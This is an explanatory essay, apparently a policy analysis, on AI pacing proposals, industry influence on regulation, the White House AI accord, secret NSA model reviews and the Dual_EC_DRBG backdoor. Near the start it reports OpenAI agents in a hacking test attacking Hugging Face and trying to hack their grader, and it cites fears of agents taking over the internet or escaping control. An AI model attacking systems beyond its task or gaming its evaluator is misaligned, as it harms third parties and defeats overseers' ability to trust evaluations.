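Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI. The other was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking ability, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

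He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wanted government support. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver.
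- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. For China, Amodei set out four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

On 30 November, the month Anthropic's shares began trading, he followed this with an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five principles, which the hostile column Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describe in more detail:

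- Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block training as well as release.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor.
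- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Amodei still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He also backed three bills to tighten export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a much vaguer essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and they want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the test for passing the first one would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman don't say where any threshold should lie or who would enforce it,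 and they don't ask for a law. OpenAI had asked for one in June, in a blueprint for a federal framework that Khan (2026) discusses in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Critics of entry barriers can find plenty to object to in Amodei's essay, but little in OpenAI's November essay alone.

### Whether small developers would pay

Lawmakers can exempt small companies, and several bills do. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A Utah bill used the same cut-off and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His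 AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If the invented audit rule had a revenue floor like Utah's, the small developer in the table would owe nothing, and a company that had just reached $500 million would pay 4 percent of its revenue. That would be a burden on the company, but the rule would hardly threaten start-ups.

Anthropic's own draft bill is harder to defend. On 17 October Sacks complained that it would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier, and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him conceding that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he puts the leading models at around 10^27 operations, about 100 times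 the cut-off. In a post quoted by the Korean outlet OhmyNews, Sacks also argued that a start-up adapting an open model of that size would "presumably" take on all the duties.

This is the critics' best evidence, because the House bill shows that a higher cut-off was available. But there is an innocent explanation for a low cut-off, which is that a high one will miss dangerous models if developers learn to train them with less computing. VandeHei and Allen also note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, which users can download and customise until few guardrails remain. A revenue floor would address much of Sacks's complaint, but it would exempt a small company even if its model was dangerous.

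The waiting period doesn't fit the argument about fixed costs. It hurts a developer most if that developer is in the lead and uses its newest model to build the next one, while a start-up that adapts somebody else's model loses nothing. If only the leaders have to wait, their competitors gain ground. The export bills fit the argument better, since they would make it harder for Chinese developers to get the chips they need to compete. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, an article in Tom's Hardware, quotes Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, as saying that calls for pacing came at a "very suspicious" time, just as cheap Chinese open models were undercutting American ones. Loke thinks the companies have both genuine safety concerns and commercial anxiety.

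### Why they don't simply slow down

Sacks replied to the September essay with "go ahead". In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow it down without an antitrust waiver or a regulator. He wrote that agreeing to slow down only in return for their preferred rules would look like blackmail. He also disputed the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei had named.

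Altman agreed with some of this. A day later he said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. At the time, though, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that no company had named a model it would delay. By the end of November, Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI had disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. How far such delays prove sincerity depends on how much the companies lose by them.

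The developers also have a reasonable case for wanting a law. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival and leave the world no safer. But companies conspiring to restrict output face the same difficulty, because any member can cheat, and they too would want the government to enforce the deal. One would expect both sincere developers and a cartel to request a binding, industry-wide slowdown, so an outsider can't tell from the request which of them is making it.

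### What a motive to exaggerate leaves standing

A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. Chicago's meatpackers profited from meat inspection, but the public still needed safe meat. How much to discount a warning depends on how much of it relies on the company's word. Il Foglio sensibly accepts that the Hugging Face incident happened, since OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face have all given accounts of it, and the victim had no reason to exaggerate what the attacker's technology could do. It objects that Amodei never explains how he got from that incident to predicting a takeover of the internet within a year. A sceptic can reject that forecast and still accept that the incident happened.

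Some warnings also come from people who don't run AI companies. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. He said this was "not a marketing stunt", according to the Times Leader editorial *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent. Malone News reports that he also acknowledged the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, so he isn't disinterested, but the admission was awkward to make while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

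Critics think Coxon's resignation was part of a campaign. Erickson points out that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months at most and that the Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before he posted. The first three accounts to spread the post belonged to people whose groups receive money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn's giving. In 2022, Coxon held a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor. One researcher sampled 3,500 accounts that reposted the post and found that 76 percent were foreign.

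The timing shows that Coxon arranged publicity in advance, as people who resign in protest often do. The foreign accounts show very little, because most people who use X live outside the United States. The money matters more, because it suggests that Coxon and the people who amplified him belong to a movement that Anthropic's investors have helped to pay for, so his alarm is not fully independent of theirs. But Erickson produces no evidence that Anthropic asked Coxon to resign or that Coxon stood to gain by it. Coxon's short stay is a better reason for caution, since he can't have seen much of the company's work. His account is reasonable evidence of what his colleagues believed, but weaker evidence that they were right.

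Some people want far stricter rules than Anthropic does. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, and Common Dreams reports that safety experts found Amodei's November proposals too weak. It would be strange for investors to promote a ban on the product they have invested in. Demands for a ban may make Anthropic's own rules look moderate, but that would be a side effect, and it gives no reason to doubt that the people demanding the ban are sincere.

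### The missing rule on liability

Erickson also noticed that Amodei's September essay asked for audits but did not mention product liability, which makes a company pay for harm its products cause. A large developer might prefer audits because a cost that grows with sales, shown in the last row of the table, takes $200 million from the large developer and only $400,000 from the small one. Sacks suspected that the companies wanted an approval process to replace liability altogether, and the Times Leader editorial feared that regulation would protect the companies when their agents did something destructive.

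In November, Amodei wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability law, and that obeying an AI statute should not protect a company from having to pay for harm. Mowshowitz quotes these passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They refute the charge that Amodei was publicly asking for immunity.

It doesn't fully answer Erickson. Amodei would leave liability roughly as it is, with companies paying when they fail to take reasonable care. He doesn't propose a stricter rule that would make developers pay for the damage their models do, however careful they had been. Such a rule could cost Anthropic much more. Altman and Brockman don't mention liability.

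Lawsuits alone are not a reliable safeguard, because they come after the harm and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns. Mowshowitz, who wants to keep liability, agrees that it isn't enough by itself. So a developer that sincerely feared its own models would have reason to ask for audits. It could also ask for stricter liability, and the critics rightly note that neither company has.

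## The view that industry influence leaves developers unchecked

Unlike Sacks and Erickson, who worry that AI companies will get regulation that suits them, many academics and campaigners worry that the companies will get hardly any regulation. Carpenter and Moss would call this corrosive capture. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes a "swift and aggressive narrative attack" on AI regulation, accompanied by a total reversal of the US government's position and a growing reluctance to regulate in Europe.

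If this view is right, reassurances are the safety announcements people should distrust. People need a check on them that the developer doesn't control. If the industry has persuaded governments not to require one, a developer faces few consequences for a false reassurance until something goes wrong.

### What policy experts told researchers

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, studied industry influence by interviewing 17 people who observe it. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at American, British and European think tanks. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy, invited additions, and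 asked which mattered most in AI.

| Route of influence | Interviews that named it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding, or lending computing power to, researchers whose work informs policy |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or releasing only flattering ones |
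| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles, jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, speaking invitations |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending officials more than they can read |

Wagner's version of information capture, in which companies flood regulators with paperwork, comes last. People in nine interviews worried that companies withhold information officials need, which is closer to the dependence Bagley describes.

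Companies often set the agenda in ways that look like good behaviour. One expert said that when companies publish their own safety policies, they "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation", because lawmakers then start from what the companies already do. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military using the military's own statistics.

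Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. An economist said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another expert said that developers had no reason to want barriers because their products were not yet profitable, an argument that is weaker now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, also concedes that technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

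The counts reflect what well-placed people believed in 17 interviews in early 2024, after the researchers had prompted them with a list, and don't measure how often the influence worked. The sample included no company lobbyists, who could have described the attempts that failed. People who cite the study as proof of capture tend to leave out that most of the interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured.

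### What a count of news reports adds

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of influence, from lobbying and bribery to "playing victim", and looked for them in 100 news articles.

The researchers chose 25 of the articles at random from a set that experts had collected on regulation and capture. The other 75 came from Reuters. To find them, they searched Google News for AI policy coverage around three international summits between October 2023 and March 2025, which produced 24,629 results. They kept only the Reuters stories, filtered them by words in the headline, picked 181 relevant ones by hand and sampled 75 of those.

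Two researchers coded each article separately and then settled their differences. At first they marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles, and in 35 they had no mechanism in common. They finally counted 249 instances and found capture in all but 11 articles. The most common kinds were efforts to shape public debate and to get around the law. Companies disregarded existing laws in 17 percent of the articles and misinterpreted them in 14 percent. The most frequent excuse was that regulation stifles innovation.

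These figures depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters sample, and the revolving door appeared in 24 and 5 percent. Companies lobby more often than Reuters reports, since much lobbying happens in private, while copyright lawsuits are public and easy to write about. The definition of capture is also very broad. Breaking copyright law may deserve a fine, but it isn't capture unless policy moves in the company's favour. Birhane and colleagues say their results don't measure any effect on regulation, and their evidence supports that caveat much better than it supports their call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

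### Lobbying money and the June executive order

The money shows at least how hard the industry is trying to influence policy. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent in 2023, and that industry hired 85 percent of them. *Capitol Hill Climbing*, by cainhillier, repeats a count by the reform group Issue One that Meta had one lobbyist for every eight members of Congress in 2024. Birhane and colleagues note that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg put tens of millions of dollars behind super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections, to promote industry-friendly policies. Brockman later co-wrote OpenAI's November essay on keeping people in control.

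Neither study nor any spending total can show what the rules would have been without the influence. The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is better evidence because it can be compared with an earlier draft. The draft would have asked developers to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks each phoned him the night before or that morning, according to Semafor reporting relayed in Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), and Trump called off the signing. The final order allows up to 30 days. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) confirms the cut and quotes a clause saying the order must not be read as creating a mandatory licence.

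Sacks, who accuses Anthropic of capturing regulators, helped weaken a safety review after leaving his White House post. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*, his call surprised White House staff, who thought he supported the order.

This is the best evidence for the view, but it has gaps. The sequence of events fits two of the three things that Carpenter and Moss want shown, a shift in policy and industry action aimed at producing it. It is harder to say whether the public lost by the change. National security officials wanted 90 days, but companies may skip a voluntary review that they find too slow. The companies didn't get everything they wanted either, since they had pushed for 14 days. They also disagreed among themselves, as OpenAI's chief lobbyist had broadly supported the original approach.

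Trump's own explanation was that he didn't want to lose the lead over China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that many governments have given up safety oversight since 2022 because they believe it will make them lose a race for AI dominance. If Trump already believed this, the callers may only have reminded him of it. He had made much the same argument in December 2025, when he signed an order against state AI laws. FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI* called the order a significant win for several major developers. But it's hard to separate this belief from the industry's influence, because the industry promotes the idea of a race. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies regularly tell policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States can beat China.

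### Safety language as an argument against rules

Companies can also use their safety work to argue that they don't need regulating. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, trace how this works with evaluations, the tests that developers run for dangerous abilities:

1. A company promises to add safeguards if tests show that its model has reached a certain level of danger. It presents the tests as rigorous, so the promise looks dependable.
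2. The same company tells lawmakers that the science of testing is too young for detailed rules.
3. Companies and governments pay for research to improve the tests.
4. That research makes the voluntary promises look more scientific, and the case for binding rules weaker.

In 2024 Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of the science was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". He was responding to SB 1047, a California safety bill that later failed. In 2023 OpenAI had also called evaluation practices nascent. Yet Anthropic's safety policy describes evaluations as providing "strong evidence" about a model's skill.

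Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests fail to protect anyone. A test may reliably catch one dangerous ability and still be too crude to write into law. But if a company tells legislators that its tests are immature, listeners should discount any reassurance based on those tests accordingly.

This account is weakest on how much industry influence affects lawmakers. For example, Google asked the European Union to keep open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. Google's request may have helped bring about the exemption, but other people wanted it too, and Yew and Judge don't try to measure how much the request mattered.

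Some critics also complain that warnings about AI draw attention away from other dangers. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that exist today, such as military systems that already help to kill people. The story, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, also lists data centres and mass surveillance among the subjects that companies might prefer to avoid. An academic whom Wei and colleagues interviewed made a similar point in 2024 about the industry's focus on text and images.

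It is plausible that the companies benefit if talk of extinction distracts officials from surveillance or weapons. But showing that it does would take evidence that officials would have dealt with those issues if the companies had kept quiet about extinction, and nobody in the story supplies any. Trump does not seem distracted by talk of risks to humanity, which he calls a hoax. Hacking is also both a present problem and part of the extinction risk, because AI agents have already broken into real systems and the extinction scenarios start from the same ability. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and fears extinction, objects for a different reason. He thinks the companies' talk uses up the political will to act on the danger. People who agree with the warnings can therefore still suspect the companies of using them to avoid regulation.

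### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September is the main test of whether voluntary promises can stand in for rules. Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, Musk's AI company. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company promised four things:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking;
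- an internal team to make sure that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing;
- an independent committee of its board of directors to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it imposes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and creates no government certification. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that there is also no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

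The companies set deadlines for these promises on 3 December, at a meeting with the government's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board committees is weaker. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), the companies "will aim" to have the committees meet by 31 January to review compliance. Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

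The company therefore chooses its auditor, and a committee of its own board judges whether it has kept its promises. Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, told the Associated Press in September that companies were promising to set their own auditing parameters and pick their own evaluators, and weren't asking for more oversight from the agency equipped to provide it. Stosz now works for one such evaluator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai also has an interest, as the head of a firm that sells accredited AI assessments.

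The scope of the audit matters as much as who pays for it. Auditors are to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what its controls are intended to do. If a developer's only safeguard against misuse were a filter designed to catch half of all dangerous requests, an auditor could confirm that it worked as intended, and the developer could truthfully announce that it had passed. Common standards could prevent this, and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to write some. But the first deadline for minimum standards falls a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor, and each company sets its own standards.

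Zuckerberg nevertheless wrote the day after the signing that the accord "should give people more confidence" that the technology will work as intended. The accord promised audits, but no auditor had started work. At the December meeting, which was about how far the companies would have to be checked, they also joined the task force in repeating the government's assessment that the new cryptographic discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

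The accord did get something from the companies. According to Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Meta's own policy statement does not mention outside audits. Meta has now promised one, and journalists can report it if the company misses the deadline. The accord's weakness also does not prove that the companies captured anyone, because Trump has resisted new AI rules throughout and might have offered the same terms without being asked.

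### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to members of Congress. Sacks attacked it for covering too many developers, and safety advocates attacked it for regulating them too lightly.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of disaster, meaning more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, or losses above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who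 found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Researchers rarely get to compare a company's public requests with its private ones. Anthropic had called in a June framework for a new agency with explicit power to block a release that carried a significant risk of catastrophe. A power to ask a judge to block a release, and only when the risk is imminent, is much narrower. Anthropic had also written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless a strong federal law existed.

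Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because the draft gave the government almost no power to write further rules and less power to shut down a model in an emergency. Mowshowitz, who would later defend Anthropic over the lattice paper, was much harsher, concluding in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could restrain everyone.

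Anthropic had some reason to be afraid, since the administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock acknowledged that even someone who takes safety seriously might want weaker shutdown powers if they didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology had raised a similar worry about the June order in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, warning that an administration could use security as a pretext to block a model for political reasons. This concern justifies judicial review of the government's actions against the company, but not overriding state laws.

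Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was a translation of the June framework for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything the company wanted. He said any override of state law should be narrow, and promised to revise the wording so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's capacity to shut down its models. He also said the draft already preserved state whistleblower laws and common-law liability. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company circulating a bill is normally stating what it wants, so Anthropic had shown it would accept a poor compromise. That seems a fair inference about September, when Cimino's team was sharing the text. By the end of November, Amodei was publicly asking for the government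 to have the power to block training as well as release.

### The reply that companies have asked for law

An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company has been calling for regulation for several years. In September 2025 the company did back SB 53, a Californian bill that required large developers to publish security policies and report incidents within 15 days, and that provided for fines (The Decoder, *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). Microsoft proposed licences for powerful models in 2023, and OpenAI wants every state law on AI safety to require independent audits.

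Other developers want less oversight. In the comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues, Google favours an industry-funded body to which developers would certify their own models, with auditors at first checking whether a company had followed its own stated process. Meta rejects review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead. The reply therefore answers the claim that the whole industry opposes law, but it does not defend Meta.

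Even companies that ask for binding law may be asking for one that constrains them little. SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose information, which helps outsiders check safety reassurances but doesn't let anyone stop a release. Companies also do some of their lobbying through trade associations. Wei and colleagues heard from a congressional staffer that these associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and from two European experts that the largest members may have the most say in what the associations do. A company can therefore call for regulation in an essay while an association it helps fund asks legislators to vote against it.

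## The view that security agencies decide what the public hears

Sacks and the AI Now Institute agree on little, but both think companies are steering the government. The opposite suspicion is that the government steers the companies, and that security agencies decide which dangers the public learns about and when. On this view, the main problem is that some dangers are never announced, since a company that can stay silent about a danger has no need to exaggerate or deny it.

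A security agency can influence what the public hears without giving an order. Suppose a developer has found something alarming and is deciding how much to publish. The agency it consults buys its models, tests them before release, and is part of a government that can shut the developer out of federal business. Officials say they would prefer the statement to leave out a certain detail. They make no threat, but the developer knows what they could do, and it may also leave out things they never asked about. Both sides can then truthfully say that the developer chose its own words.

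The NSA has another reason to prefer silence, because it reads foreign secrets as well as protecting American ones. A flaw in a common cipher exposes American banks, but also foreign governments that use the cipher, until they learn of it. Announcing the flaw helps the banks but deprives the agency of a source. This conflict is publicly known, since officials have a formal process for weighing those interests when they find flaws in software.

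### Unpublicised reviews of models

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by the news outlet Axios on 6 December, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. The article describes this as in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". It also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that it isn't clear why officials keep this quiet.

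According to VandeHei, the trouble over encryption had been building since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the government asked the labs to pause it.

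VandeHei names no models and gives no reasons for the rejections. The article attributes them to "the administration", not specifically to the NSA. Readers can't tell whether the rejected models include the ones Anthropic had to suspend in June, a suspension that was public knowledge. It is also unclear how the government could reject a model, since Trump's June order made review voluntary and ruled out a mandatory licence. A company might hold a model back because it shares the officials' worry, wants their business, or fears what they would do if it refused.

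If the report is right, people who say that nobody checks the developers are partly wrong. But a secret check does little for public trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 models have a serious flaw. If developers announce all 20, the public can assume that any model it hears nothing about is sound. If officials persuade developers to keep quiet about half of the flawed models, the public will hear nothing about 90 models, and 10 of those, or about 11 percent, will be flawed. Secrecy also prevents a developer from reassuring the public that its model has passed a demanding NSA test.

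VandeHei calls the arrangement "smart, proactive thinking", partly because the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models. That is a good argument for having the NSA do the testing, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know that the tests take place.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force is the government's public task force for these matters, and its December meeting produced the deadlines for company audits. Trump announced it on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton to lead it. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had become director of national intelligence on 3 August and oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton.

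Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It has 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science council, which Sacks co-chairs, for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter also raises the question of whether AI labs should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their safeguards.

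The first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, but the leaders warned AI companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and one of three vice chairs, is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about incidents. This could get dangerous flaws fixed sooner. Intelligence and defence officials would also hear about those flaws before the public does, and could advise the companies on what to say.

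The rest of the task force's leadership fits the theory less well. One vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, runs the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. Another, Scott Kupor, used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes. That venture capital firm helped fund the super PACs promoting industry-friendly policies, so someone who suspects the industry of capturing the government could cite the same task force.

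### Massie's suspicion and the history behind it

On 2 December, the day of the NSA's warning, the Republican congressman Thomas Massie posted a video in which he said, "It's not about keeping it from China. It's about keeping it from you." RedState's *Green Beret Congressman Sends Massie a Message He Won't Forget* (2026) makes clear that he was talking about a scandal over Nvidia's AI chips, not encryption. Massie, who says he spent six years at MIT's AI lab, thinks technology executives and the government are trying to hang on to power. He also said "you can't ban math", which is close to Goldwasser's objection to pausing cryptography research.

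Another Republican, Pat Harrigan, replied with a hypothetical in which he used an unrestricted version of Claude to design a bioweapon that would kill only Massie. Harrigan gave a reason to keep some capabilities out of the wrong hands, but he didn't answer Massie's question about who decides.

Applied to encryption, Massie's suspicion would be that officials talk about foreign enemies while hiding a weakness from their own citizens in order to exploit it. Massie offered no evidence of this, but a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG is a well-known precedent. The NSA had promoted it, and NIST included it in a standard in 2006.

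Programs make encryption keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s*. An attack on it could work like this:

1. At each step the generator multiplies *P* by *s* and takes the horizontal coordinate of the result as its new *s*.
2. It then multiplies *Q* by the new *s* and outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of that point, leaving out 16 bits.
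3. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. They see one output and try all 65,536 values of the missing bits, which gives them a short list of candidates for the point *sQ*.
4. They multiply each candidate by *d*. For the right one, *d* × *sQ* equals *sP*, and its horizontal coordinate is the generator's next secret number. A little more output tells them which candidate was right, and from then on they can predict everything the generator produces.

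Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007. They didn't accuse anyone of knowing *d*, and the standard stayed in place. In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica published reports based on documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. The documents described a programme costing about $250 million a year that worked, among other things, to weaken commercial encryption and influence its standards. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. NIST removed the generator from its draft guidance in April 2014.

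Nobody outside the NSA has proved that the agency holds *d*, but few cryptographers doubt that the generator was a deliberate back door. NIST's standard was therefore a false reassurance, which companies accepted because they trusted NIST. The weakness was also open to others. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced the value of *Q* in Juniper's version of the generator, which let them exploit the same design.

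In an older case, the NSA's secrecy hid a real protection. In the 1970s, cryptographers suspected the agency had tampered with the Data Encryption Standard, an American cipher designed at IBM. Don Coppersmith of IBM explained in 1994 that the designers had strengthened it against a method of attack that was not yet publicly known, and had kept their reasons secret after talking to the NSA. But the agency had also favoured a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every key. The NSA has therefore kept quiet both to protect people and to spy on them, and for years outsiders could not tell which it was doing.

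### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Much of the evidence about how the government can pressure a developer comes from Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon, to which the NSA belongs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives this sequence of events:

- In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.
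- On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.
- On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, saying that some uses went beyond what the technology could "safely and reliably do".
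- On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with the company.
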